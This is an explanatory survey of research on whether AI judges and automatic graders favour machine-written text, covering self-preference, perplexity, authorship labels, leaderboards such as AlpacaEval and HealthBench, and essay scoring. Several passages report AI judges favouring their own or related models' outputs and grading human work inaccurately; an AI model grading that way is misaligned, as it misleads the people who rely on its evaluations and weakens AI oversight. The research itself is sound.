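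Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern across model families. A judge's typical perplexity, converted from the reported log-probabilities, was about 2 on text from its own family and 4 on text from another. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated own-family preference from 0.299 to 0.116 on a log-odds scale, a fall of 61%, but the remaining preference was still statistically significant. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference, because something else could make text both easier to predict and better. They measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

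If predictability were the whole explanation, a judge should like its own text best, other models' text next and human text least. Laurito and colleagues found only part of this order, since judges chose other models' product descriptions over human ones about as often as they chose their own. If the judges' own text was much more predictable to them, as in the other studies, it should have had a clearer advantage. Perhaps extra predictability stops mattering once a text is predictable enough, but that would be a different theory.

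### Where predictability falls short

Perplexity also predicts judges' choices rather weakly. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge, M-Prometheus 14B, was more likely to pick an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

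*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. If familiarity explained self-preference, judges should have shown none on these outputs. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, they still scored 1.48 on a set of programming tasks but only 1.03 on a set of health questions. The health result is close to what the familiarity theory predicts, so only the programming result is clear evidence against it.

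Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each chose 30 sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing who had chosen them. A simple classifier could identify the chooser 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so each model had recognisable habits. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and dropped two judges that barely distinguished between sets, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

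They argue that a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, so familiarity doesn't explain much. This is weaker evidence against the perplexity theory than it looks, because all the sentences came from the same list. No set was in the judge's own wording, and differences in perplexity may have been small. The experiment shows that judges don't favour their own choice of content, but it doesn't show whether they favour predictable prose.

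A counterexample comes from *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges and reward models on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Judges scored answers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale in the most generously scored languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in Italian, French or Spanish. Reward models tended to give higher scores in languages whose text they predicted less well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Similarly, two judges tended to give higher scores in languages where they were less certain, as measured by how much five repeated judgments disagreed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model is more lenient in a language such as Hindi because it has only a vague idea of what good writing in that language looks like.

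This seems to contradict Wataoka and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues added up the surprise over the whole answer, while Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, which averages it over tokens. Models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens, which raises the total but not necessarily the average. The average was nearly the same across the 23 languages.

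The result also changes within a single language, where the reward models mostly gave lower scores to chat answers with higher total surprise, as the perplexity theory predicts. Total surprise also rises with length, so some of this may be a penalty for long answers. A judge comparing a human and a machine description in English is likewise comparing texts in one language. The multilingual result shows that uncertainty doesn't always lower a score, but it doesn't refute the theory for texts in the same language.

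A decisive test would make human text more or less predictable without changing its quality, and measure whether the judge's preference changed. Awuni and colleagues call for this kind of experiment on model families, but none of these studies included one.

### Shared training

Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and some also learn from other models' outputs. Developers usually adjust their models to suit human raters, whose tastes may be similar across companies. These ratings can shape both how a model writes and which text it scores highly as a judge. If raters like tidy lists, for example, one model will write more of them and another will score them highly, even if neither was trained on the other's text.

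*Preference Leakage* (2025) is the most direct test of whether a judge favours models that learned from its output. The researchers trained "student" models on answers written by a larger model, then used that model as the judge. Some of the students were Mistral and Qwen models trained on data from GPT-4o or Llama 3.3. In most pairings on two chatbot benchmarks, the judge strongly preferred the student trained on its own answers. Some judges and students had different developers and original training, so the shared data was enough to produce a preference.

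Judges showed more bias towards smaller student models than larger ones. The researchers suggest that a small model may learn only features that appear very often in its training data, such as format, and that the judge responds to these. This would link shared training to the surface features that judges reward. But the experiment doesn't show that a judge favours models with which it shares no synthetic data. The preference would extend to machine text in general only if most of the industry had trained on such data.

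*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar 39 models were to each of nine judges, without controlling what made them similar. The judges marked the models' answers to hard questions from 14 fields, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The researchers compare this to affinity bias, the tendency of interviewers to prefer candidates with knowledge and traits like their own.

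On questions with right and wrong answers, a judge could favour another model's text without preferring machine prose, because a judge that shares the model's error will accept it as correct. The finding therefore matters most when judges check facts or reasoning, and much less when they rate product descriptions. Awuni and colleagues used a numerical representation of each text to measure the overall similarity in meaning and style between judge and writer, and found that it did not predict the judge's choices. Their measure was too broad to isolate features such as lists or hedging.

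Shared training fits the product experiment better than predictability alone. It can explain why judges from several families all favoured GPT-4's descriptions much more than GPT-3.5's, and why they favoured other models' text about as much as their own. Quality could also explain why the judges agreed, but human readers preferred the sellers' versions. The shared-training explanation is hard to disprove because developers rarely publish enough about their data to show which models share which data.

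### Recognising a machine author

A judge might instead score text higher because it detects that a machine wrote it. This idea came from research on self-recognition. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to pick out their own summaries, which the models did most easily when the alternative was a human summary. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But a model can tell its own summary from a human one just by noticing which is machine-written, so some apparent self-recognition may be recognition of machine text in general.

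The study of rubric-based evaluation found a similar link between self-recognition and self-preference in 2026. Nine open models guessed whether they had written each output. On the programming tasks, self-preference was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly recognised as its own, and lower for those it didn't. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a judge may recognise its most typical outputs and like them for the same features.

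Researchers can test more directly whether judges reward machine authorship by changing the author named on a label, truthfully or not, while keeping the text the same. If judges do reward it, labelling a text as AI-written should raise its score, but in most experiments the label has lowered it.

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in many styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage. The judges, 556 people and 13 models, chose the version that better matched the named style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often the judges chose the machine version.

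| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's text | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, text by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

In the first experiment, the models favoured text labelled as human 2.5 times as strongly as people did. The original labels gave Queneau's name and his translator's, which might have added prestige, but the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar effect. Calling the machine's version the work of an "award-winning AI" also produced a similar effect. *The human-authorship halo* also tested labels on literary style, with results in the same direction.

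One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. With correct labels, the AI judges chose this version in 11 of 38 trials. When the label credited it to a human, they chose it in 23 of 36, and some praised it for obeying the rule. People who saw the swapped labels chose it less often (6 of 33) than people who saw the correct ones (12 of 31). Haverals and Martin suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to defer to people, and that the text models are trained on often criticises AI writing when it mentions it. They did not test either explanation.

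*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich, reports a smaller penalty. Most of the models tested agreed slightly less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The four models wrote statements on 24 controversial topics and rated how far they agreed with each one, for 192,000 ratings in all. When the prompt named no source, their ratings matched more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the university's account of the research.

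Ratings dropped much more when the prompt named "a person from China" as the author, even with the Chinese model DeepSeek as judge. The ratings measured agreement with an opinion, not writing quality, so they are only weak evidence about how judges rate essays or summaries. But they show that a label can change a rating through what the judge associates with the author, regardless of the text.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, November 2026) used a subtler cue and newer judges. Popov had three models score his own writing from 0 to 10 under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". He then repeated the test on 90 model-written texts. The table gives the average effect of a model's name in the filename.

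| Judge | Four human texts | 90 machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the baseline for the human texts combines a neutral filename with "Sergey", while the baseline for the machine texts uses three human names. The effects are small, and on the human texts they depend heavily on the document. When the filename named a model, Claude scored Popov's book extract 0.23 points higher but his teaching assignment 0.15 points lower.

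Scores also depended on how the judge received the filename. The service Popov used removed filenames, so he typed them into the prompt. Claude then gave one text 4.25 when the filename contained "Claude" and 3.56 when it was neutral. When he uploaded the same text as a file, the advantage disappeared, with scores of 4.49 for the Claude filename and 4.77 for the neutral one. Popov's results suggest that judges mildly penalise machine texts when they are attributed to a machine, but not in every case.

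### Why both preferences can exist

A judge can favour unlabelled machine prose and still mark down text that it believes a machine wrote. The prose and the label are separate pieces of evidence, and they can push the score in opposite directions. A simple model of a pairwise comparison is

$$P(\text{judge picks machine text}) = \sigma(s + \ell)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s$ is the pull of the machine prose and $\ell$ is the pull of the labels. Without labels, $\ell$ is zero. In the larger experiment by Haverals and Martin, the 54.5% without labels gives $s = 0.18$, a slight pull towards the machine text. The other two figures give $\ell = -0.59$ for correct labels and $+0.47$ for swapped ones. The labels were therefore about three times as strong as the prose, and correct ones turned a slight preference for machine text into a clear preference for human text.

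The science-fiction exercise shows the same pattern, with a stronger initial preference. The 13 models chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 trials without labels, 18 of 39 with correct labels and 33 of 39 with swapped labels. Popov's data show a similar pattern for self-preference. When the filename was neutral, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts by their own families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, but both gave machine texts lower scores when the filename named a model.

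If a judge silently recognised machine text and reacted as it does to a label, its preference for that text would usually weaken, but not necessarily disappear. The judges in the product experiment chose GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, which corresponds to $s = 2.09$. A label effect of −0.59 would lower that only to 82%. This calculation combines results from two different tasks, but it shows how a judge could mark text down for being machine-written and still strongly prefer it.

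A judge that recognises machine-written text without being told might still respond differently from one that sees a label. A label can trigger whatever the judge associates with the word "AI", while a judge that only finds a text familiar may never form an explicit belief about who wrote it. If so, recognition is hard to tell apart from the preference for predictable text.

Recognition is a more promising explanation for self-preference. In the second part of their experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story ingredients was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores when told the selection was their own, by 0.43 points on average, whoever had really made it. Eight of the ten gave significantly lower scores under the "another language model" label than with no label. In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label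 raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

Given these results, recognition could produce a preference for other models' text only if judges mistake that text for their own. A judge that easily distinguishes its own writing from a person's, but often confuses it with another model's, may raise the other model's score as it would its own. Researchers could test this by asking judges to identify the texts they wrote, then checking whether the preference for other models' text is concentrated among those the judges misidentify as their own.

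## How do chatbot leaderboards judged by models treat human-written answers?

Most chatbot leaderboards judged by models contain no human-written answers, so their rankings can't reveal whether the judge favours machine text, even strongly. A few benchmarks do use human answers. Some show them to the judge as a guide, and others include them as a baseline to compare with the models' answers. In OpenAI's health benchmarks, where a model does the grading, doctors' answers scored below those of the company's best systems. In GDPval, where human experts do the grading, professionals' work beat the best of the seven models in the original 2025 study slightly more often than not.

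### How AlpacaEval ranks a model

AlpacaEval comes from Tatsu Lab, a research group at Stanford University. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, a new model gets its score in four steps:

1. The model answers a fixed set of 805 instructions, most of them simple requests.
2. The software pairs each answer with a reference answer to the same instruction. In the first version, the reference answers came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. In AlpacaEval 2.0, they come from GPT-4 Turbo.
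3. A judge reads the instruction and both answers, in random order, and decides which is better. The first version used GPT-4 as the judge, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo. The newer judge can split its vote, so if it gives the new model's answer an 80% chance of being better, that answer earns 0.8.
4. The software averages these results over all the instructions.

The average is the model's win rate:

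$$WR = \frac{1}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the vote that the new model's answer to instruction $i$ received. The reference model scores 50% by definition. On the original leaderboard, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, which left better models little room to score higher, and text-davinci-001 scored 15.2%. The entry named "alpaca-farm-ppo-human" is a model trained on human preferences, not a person.

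In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers and judges them. If it favours its own text, it lowers every other model's win rate. A general preference for machine text would not have this effect.

A person could compete by writing all 805 answers by hand, since the software takes a file of instructions and answers. But the score would then reflect both the quality of the answers and the judge's preferences. If blind readers found the person's answers exactly as good as the reference answers, but the judge gave machine text the bonus of 1 used in an earlier example, the person's win rate would be 27% instead of 50%.

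Other well-known leaderboards leave out human answers too, as a comparison by Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, shows:

| Benchmark | Instructions | Each answer competes with | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | Nothing (pointwise scoring) | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo's answer | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | An early GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 Turbo |
| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo's answer | Three models |
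| Chatbot Arena | No fixed set | Another chatbot's answer | Human visitors |

### What agreement with human voters covers

Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* claims its rankings correlate closely with rankings based on human judgments. The documentation reports a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena for a version that corrects win rates for length.

It also reports agreement on single answers. Four people compared the same two answers to each of about 650 instructions. One person matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, and GPT-4 matched the majority 69.2% of the time. This is a low bar, since a rule that always picks the longer answer would match the majority 62.2% of the time. The same rule ranks models badly, with a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, so agreement on single answers and agreement on rankings are different things. (Only nine models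 went into that ranking, and the documentation warns that the correlations are not very reliable.)

Neither figure covers human-written answers, because the people who supplied the verdicts compared two machine answers, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. Any bonus a judge gives machine text applies to both answers and cancels out, so the correlation could be 0.98 whether the bonus was zero or very large. A judge can therefore predict very well which of two chatbots people prefer and still badly underrate human-written answers. This may have happened to the short answers people wrote for Hugging Face's 2023 test.

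High agreement can also mean that judges and people make the same mistakes. The documentation says that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy, and it advises against using the benchmark for important decisions such as whether to release a model.

### Human answers as a guide for the judge

HREF, which Lyu and colleagues released in December 2024, has 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, including brainstorming, summarising and fact checking. Human experts wrote each instruction and an answer to it. Each new model on the leaderboard competes against Llama 3.1 405B, not against the human answers, and Llama 3.1 70B is the judge.

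The human answer helps decide the winner in nine of the 11 categories. In seven of these, the judge compares the two machine answers with the human one to check whether each is accurate, natural and faithful to the instruction. For the other two, fact-checking and open questions, an older language model, RoBERTa, picks whichever machine answer is more similar to the human one. The judge did better without the human answer for brainstorming and summarising, so it isn't given one in those categories.

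Lyu and colleagues chose these methods by testing them against 16 human annotators, who compared 1,752 pairs of machine answers. The table shows how often each judge matched the majority.

| Judge | Without the human answer | With the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 | 58.7% | 56.8% |

Individual annotators matched the majority 67.0% of the time. Picking the best method for each category raised Llama 3.1 70B's agreement to 69.4%, though this figure is slightly inflated because the methods were chosen and tested on the same pairs. Human answers also helped the judges more than answers by GPT-4 Turbo did.

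Lyu and colleagues then entered the human answers as competitors. All four judges strongly preferred the machine answers, including the three that had made better decisions when given a human answer for reference. They argue that this is probably because judges favor the style of machine text, while people may prefer human style or care more about correctness. They concluded that human answers are more useful as a reference for judges than as competing answers.

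This shows a preference, but not that the preference is wrong. Some of the human-written answers may have been worse, and the annotators never saw them, so the judge's ratings of those answers can't be compared with human ratings.

The open questions show the opposite distortion, because similarity to the human answer decides the winner and some very weak models do extremely well. The small 2023 model gpt4all-13b-snoozy won 90.2% of the time on open questions but only 9.9% overall. Mistral Large, one of the two top models, won 58.8% on open questions and 47.6% overall. The weak models probably gave short, plain answers, as the people did. Favoring such answers isn't necessarily unfair, since always picking the shorter answer matched the annotators 61.6% of the time in this category. But the results show how much a ranking can depend on whether the method rewards similarity to human text.

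*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), a medical benchmark, uses human answers in a similar way. It collected answers from four to six clinicians to each of 47 questions on women's health. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads these answers before it marks a model's answer on 23 criteria. The leaderboard ranks 22 models but does not include the clinicians.

The clinicians wrote 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500. The judge must also fail an answer on any criterion it doesn't clearly meet. If Maurya and colleagues had scored the clinicians under this rule, short answers would have lost points for everything they left out, including details a doctor had considered unnecessary. HealthBench, which does score doctors' answers, has this problem.

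### Doctors' answers in HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations built with help from 262 physicians. OpenAI claimed that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to the benchmark's examples, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

Each conversation has its own list of criteria. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something that a good answer should contain and negative points if it describes something harmful or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the rule for combining these decisions, which amounts to

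$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points available}}$$

Suppose a list gives an answer 6 points for sending the patient to hospital and 4 for asking about medication, and subtracts 5 for suggesting an unsafe dose. An answer that only sends the patient to hospital scores 6/10, or 0.6. If it also suggests the unsafe dose, it scores 1/10, or 0.1.

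This method leaves less room for the judge's taste in prose than asking which of two answers is better, because each decision concerns one specific point. But it rewards answers that cover more. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and 70% of the criteria it applied described content that an answer should include. A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria of that kind.

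Doctors who wrote their answers without AI help scored lowest in the first comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Other doctors started from answers by September 2024 models and improved them. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors without human editing.

Doctors scored better when they edited a machine draft than when they wrote without one. The draft may have reminded them of medical points they would have missed. It also gave them the length and layout of a chatbot's reply, and the comparison can't separate these two effects. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. Self-preference may also have affected the scores, because GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the winners.

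OpenAI checked its grader against physicians. The test set has 29,511 items, each pairing an answer with one criterion, and physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether the answer met it. The measure is a balanced F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights "met" and "not met" equally, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and the average physician 0.65. A partial re-run in *Does the Citation Matter?* gave almost the same score for GPT-4.1.

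All the answers in this test set came from models, so the result shows only that GPT-4.1 grades machine answers about as a physician would. It doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 is equally accurate on answers by doctors. A doctor might cover a point in three words of shorthand that another doctor would accept but GPT-4.1 would miss. Doctors' scores would then be too low, even though GPT-4.1 had passed this test.

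### The harder version for clinicians

OpenAI announced HealthBench Professional on April 22, 2026, as Optometry Times (2026) reported. It has 525 difficult cases from clinicians' conversations with AI, and it includes a human baseline. The physicians who wrote the baseline answers had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists these scores out of 100:

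| Source of the answers | Score | Lead over the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians tied with Gemini and beat Grok by more than seven points, so the grader doesn't automatically place human text last. It may still favor machine text. If it gave machine text five extra points, for example, an unbiased grader would rank the physicians above every model except the version for clinicians.

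Some of the gaps are also too small to trust. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their own company's medical system and estimated the sampling error of its score at about 2.3 points. If the physicians' score is equally uncertain, GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead could be due to chance, but the 15.3-point lead of the version for clinicians could not.

Scores also depend on the grader. MDIA scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4, the grader OpenAI uses, and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. MDIA runs on Gemini models, so the higher score may reflect a preference for answers from the same model family, or Gemini may give all answers higher scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that giving their system the whole conversation, instead of only the user's last message, raised its score by 5 to 6 points. Differences in procedure can therefore be as large as most models' lead over the physicians.

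Newer models have scored much higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 57.8. These scores exclude the version for clinicians and include a deduction for long answers. If the physicians' 43.7 is comparable, these models lead by 14 to 15 points. A modest bonus for machine text could not explain a gap that large, though the doctors' habit of leaving things out might explain a good part of it.

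Newer graders also agree well with physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, tested several on 997 items. Claude Opus 5.5 and a small Qwen model both reached a balanced F1 of 0.85 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.80, while agreement between physicians was 0.76. But the graders were scored against a reference verdict, which is probably less noisy than one physician's opinion, so the comparison may favour them.

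Physicians could test the grader directly, at low cost by the standards of these projects, by marking the baseline answers on the same criteria GPT-5.4 uses. Comparing the gap between GPT-5.4's marks and physicians' marks on doctors' answers with the same gap on machine-written answers would show whether the model is harsher on doctors' text.

### Professionals' work in GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the comparison with humans beyond chat. They asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to supply tasks from their own work. The finished work includes spreadsheets, slides and legal documents as well as text. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public took a professional almost seven hours each on average.

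Other experts from the same occupation then compared the professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, and the professionals' work won the other 52.4%. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. When the experts preferred the professional's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions.

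Human experts gave these verdicts, so an AI judge's preferences can't have affected them. But the experts may sometimes have guessed who did the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. People tend to rate a text lower when it is labeled as machine-written, so the models may have won less often because the experts recognized their work.

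The experts also disagreed a good deal. When a new group compared GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's with the professional's work, they favored GPT-5 in about 23% of their ratings.

OpenAI built an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to save time and money. It makes the same comparisons as the experts. For each one, let $H$ be the expert's verdict and $A$ the grader's, with 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is the average of

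$$1 - |H - A|$$

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so these figures are less close than they look.

Agreement also doesn't measure the direction of a grader's errors. Suppose experts prefer the professional's work in 60 of 100 comparisons and the model's in 40. One grader makes 34 mistakes, 17 in each direction, so it still gives the model 40 wins. A second grader also makes 34 mistakes, but all in the model's favour, so it gives the model 74 wins. Both agree with the experts 66% of the time, but only the second is biased overall, raising the model's win rate from 40% to 74%.

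Patwardhan and colleagues break agreement down by model, but this doesn't show whether the grader favors machine or human text either. Agreement between the grader and the experts was highest for the weakest models, as expected, since a grader that always chose the professional's work over GPT-4o's would nearly always match the experts. It was lower for OpenAI's strongest models, which they relate to earlier evidence of self-preference. To test for a preference for machine text, they would need to compare the win rates that the grader and the experts gave to other developers' models. They recommend human experts as the standard method and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

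### Which benchmarks are in use in 2026

AlpacaEval's website invites developers to submit new models, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the rankings. GPT-4 Turbo, its judge and reference, dates from 2023. Researchers have been using newer benchmarks. In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested models on HealthBench and four others:

- Arena-Hard v2, the successor to Arena-Hard, still uses pairwise comparison with a reference answer. The judge sees each pair in both orders.
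- WritingBench scores writing on criteria chosen for each request.
- Creative Writing v3 can rank models through pairwise comparisons, but the researchers used only its scoring criteria.
- ResearchQA checks how fully an answer covers a list of points.

Except for Arena-Hard v2, these tests score each answer against criteria, without comparing it to another answer. This makes human-written answers easier to include, since they could be scored the same way as a model's. Using the same scoring doesn't guarantee fair treatment, as the scores for the Reddit stories showed.

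A well-known benchmark may also now be run with a different judge from the one its creators used. The same researchers replaced the original judges with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. On HealthBench's test set of physicians' verdicts, it scored 0.62, below both GPT-4.1 and the average physician. A benchmark creator's findings about how well the original judge agrees with people don't automatically apply to a replacement.

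GDPval may also lose its human baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a win rate has no natural ceiling, because they can replace the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong models. This would remove the only human work from the comparison. AlpacaEval also replaced its baseline, but with GPT-4 Turbo in place of another model, text-davinci-003.

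## Do automatic graders overrate machine-written essays?

Essay grading is a better test of whether AI judges prefer machine-written text than chatbot leaderboards are, because it always involves human writing, which teachers have usually marked already. E-rater, an older scoring program, gave machine-written essays higher marks than expert raters did. It's less clear whether language models also overrate machine-written essays, since most studies of them as graders include only student essays.

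### Two kinds of grader

Older essay-scoring software works from measurements. E-rater, which helps to score the GRE (an admissions test for postgraduate study), measures many features of an essay, and Zhong and colleagues used seven of them in their comparison. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, style and mechanics, which covers punctuation and capital letters. The other three are the number of sections in the essay's argument, their average length and the average length of its words. Developers take essays that people have marked and look for the weights that best reproduce those marks. In the simplest version,

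$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

where each $f$ is a measurement and each $w$ its weight.

The weights rely on the tendency of students who punctuate well to argue well too. Machine text doesn't follow this pattern, because it contains few errors even when its argument is weak. ETS, which runs the GRE, gives this as the reason e-rater scores AI essays higher than human raters do.

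A language model with a rubric can grade essays without marked examples. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, the model read each essay nine times, once per criterion. Each prompt described the exam task, the criterion, and what an essay must do to earn 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for it. Such a grader could recognise an empty argument, but fluent prose might still raise its marks for content. Lundgren (2024), in *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, found that adding detailed criteria and sample papers to the prompt did little to bring GPT-4's grades closer to teachers'. He suspects that the model was mainly marking general qualities such as language and style.

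Some graders combine the two approaches by training a language model on human marks. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) reports that these graders may score some genres of GPT text higher even when trained only on human essays, possibly because such text is familiar to them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar finding to a 2025 paper by Bevilacqua and colleagues, which may be a later version of the 2023 paper. The familiarity explanation is plausible, since Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of GRE essays and found the students' essays much less predictable than the machine-written ones.

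### The GRE essays

A proper test needs people and the automatic grader to mark both student and machine essays on the same topics, without knowing who wrote them. The gap between the grader's and people's scores on student essays is then subtracted from the same gap on machine essays, which removes the grader's general leniency or severity. If the grader is a language model, it should also be unrelated to the model that wrote the essays.

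In 2024, Zhong and colleagues ran the machine-essay half of this test. Ten models each wrote 100 essays on each of two GRE topics, such as whether governments should fund research with unclear consequences. Professional GRE raters, who didn't know that any of the essays came from AI, scored all 200 essays from each model from 0 to 6. The five proprietary models averaged between 4.02 and 4.78. A score of 4 means a competent analysis, and 5 means a thoughtful, well-developed one.

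E-rater gave all ten models higher averages than the raters did. Six of them show the range:

| Writer | Human raters | E-rater | E-rater's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The original Llama had no training in following instructions, and the raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower. E-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. E-rater evidently failed to detect serious faults that the raters noticed, since equal leniency with every essay would have raised every model's scores by about the same amount. But it might overrate a student essay with tidy sentences and no argument just as much, so the table doesn't show that the problem is specific to machine text.

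The feature measurements suggest that the extra marks came from qualities unrelated to how good the argument was. GPT-4o's grammar was only slightly cleaner than the students', but it made about half as many mechanics and usage errors for its length. Its words averaged 5.9 letters, compared with 5.1 for the students. A typical GPT-4o essay had about 12 sections of 44 words and a typical student essay had about eight of 73, based on converting e-rater's logarithmic measurements back to ordinary numbers.

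The student figures come from 200 essays people wrote for the 2021 test, before ChatGPT existed. Zhong and colleagues used these essays to train software that detects AI writing, but did not report the essays' scores. The GRE uses both human raters and e-rater, so both sets of scores probably exist, and publishing them would complete the comparison. If e-rater and the human raters agreed on average about the students' essays, as earlier research suggests, the difference of differences would be 0.30 to 0.79 points for the five models in the table from GPT-4o to Gemini and Mistral.

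### The Estonian exams

The January 2026 study of Estonia's exams gives three of the four averages. Two human markers gave 764 trial essays by 12th-grade students an average of 13.95 out of 27. GPT-4.1, instructed to be strict, gave the same essays an average of 18.2. It then wrote 20 essays and gave them an average of 26.95, with full marks for 19 and one point off the other for spelling. Neither human marker gave full marks to more than seven student essays, and no student received full marks from both.

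No human marked the machine essays. GPT-4.1 scored the students' essays about 4.3 points higher than human markers did, so if it inflated its own essays' scores by the same amount, human markers would give those essays about 22.7. A lower human average would mean that GPT-4.1 had overrated its own essays more than the students'. A higher average would be hard to interpret, because GPT-4.1 could not have added the full 4.3 points without exceeding the maximum score of 27. The experiment also can't separate a preference for machine text from a preference for the grader's own text, since GPT-4.1 both wrote and graded the essays.

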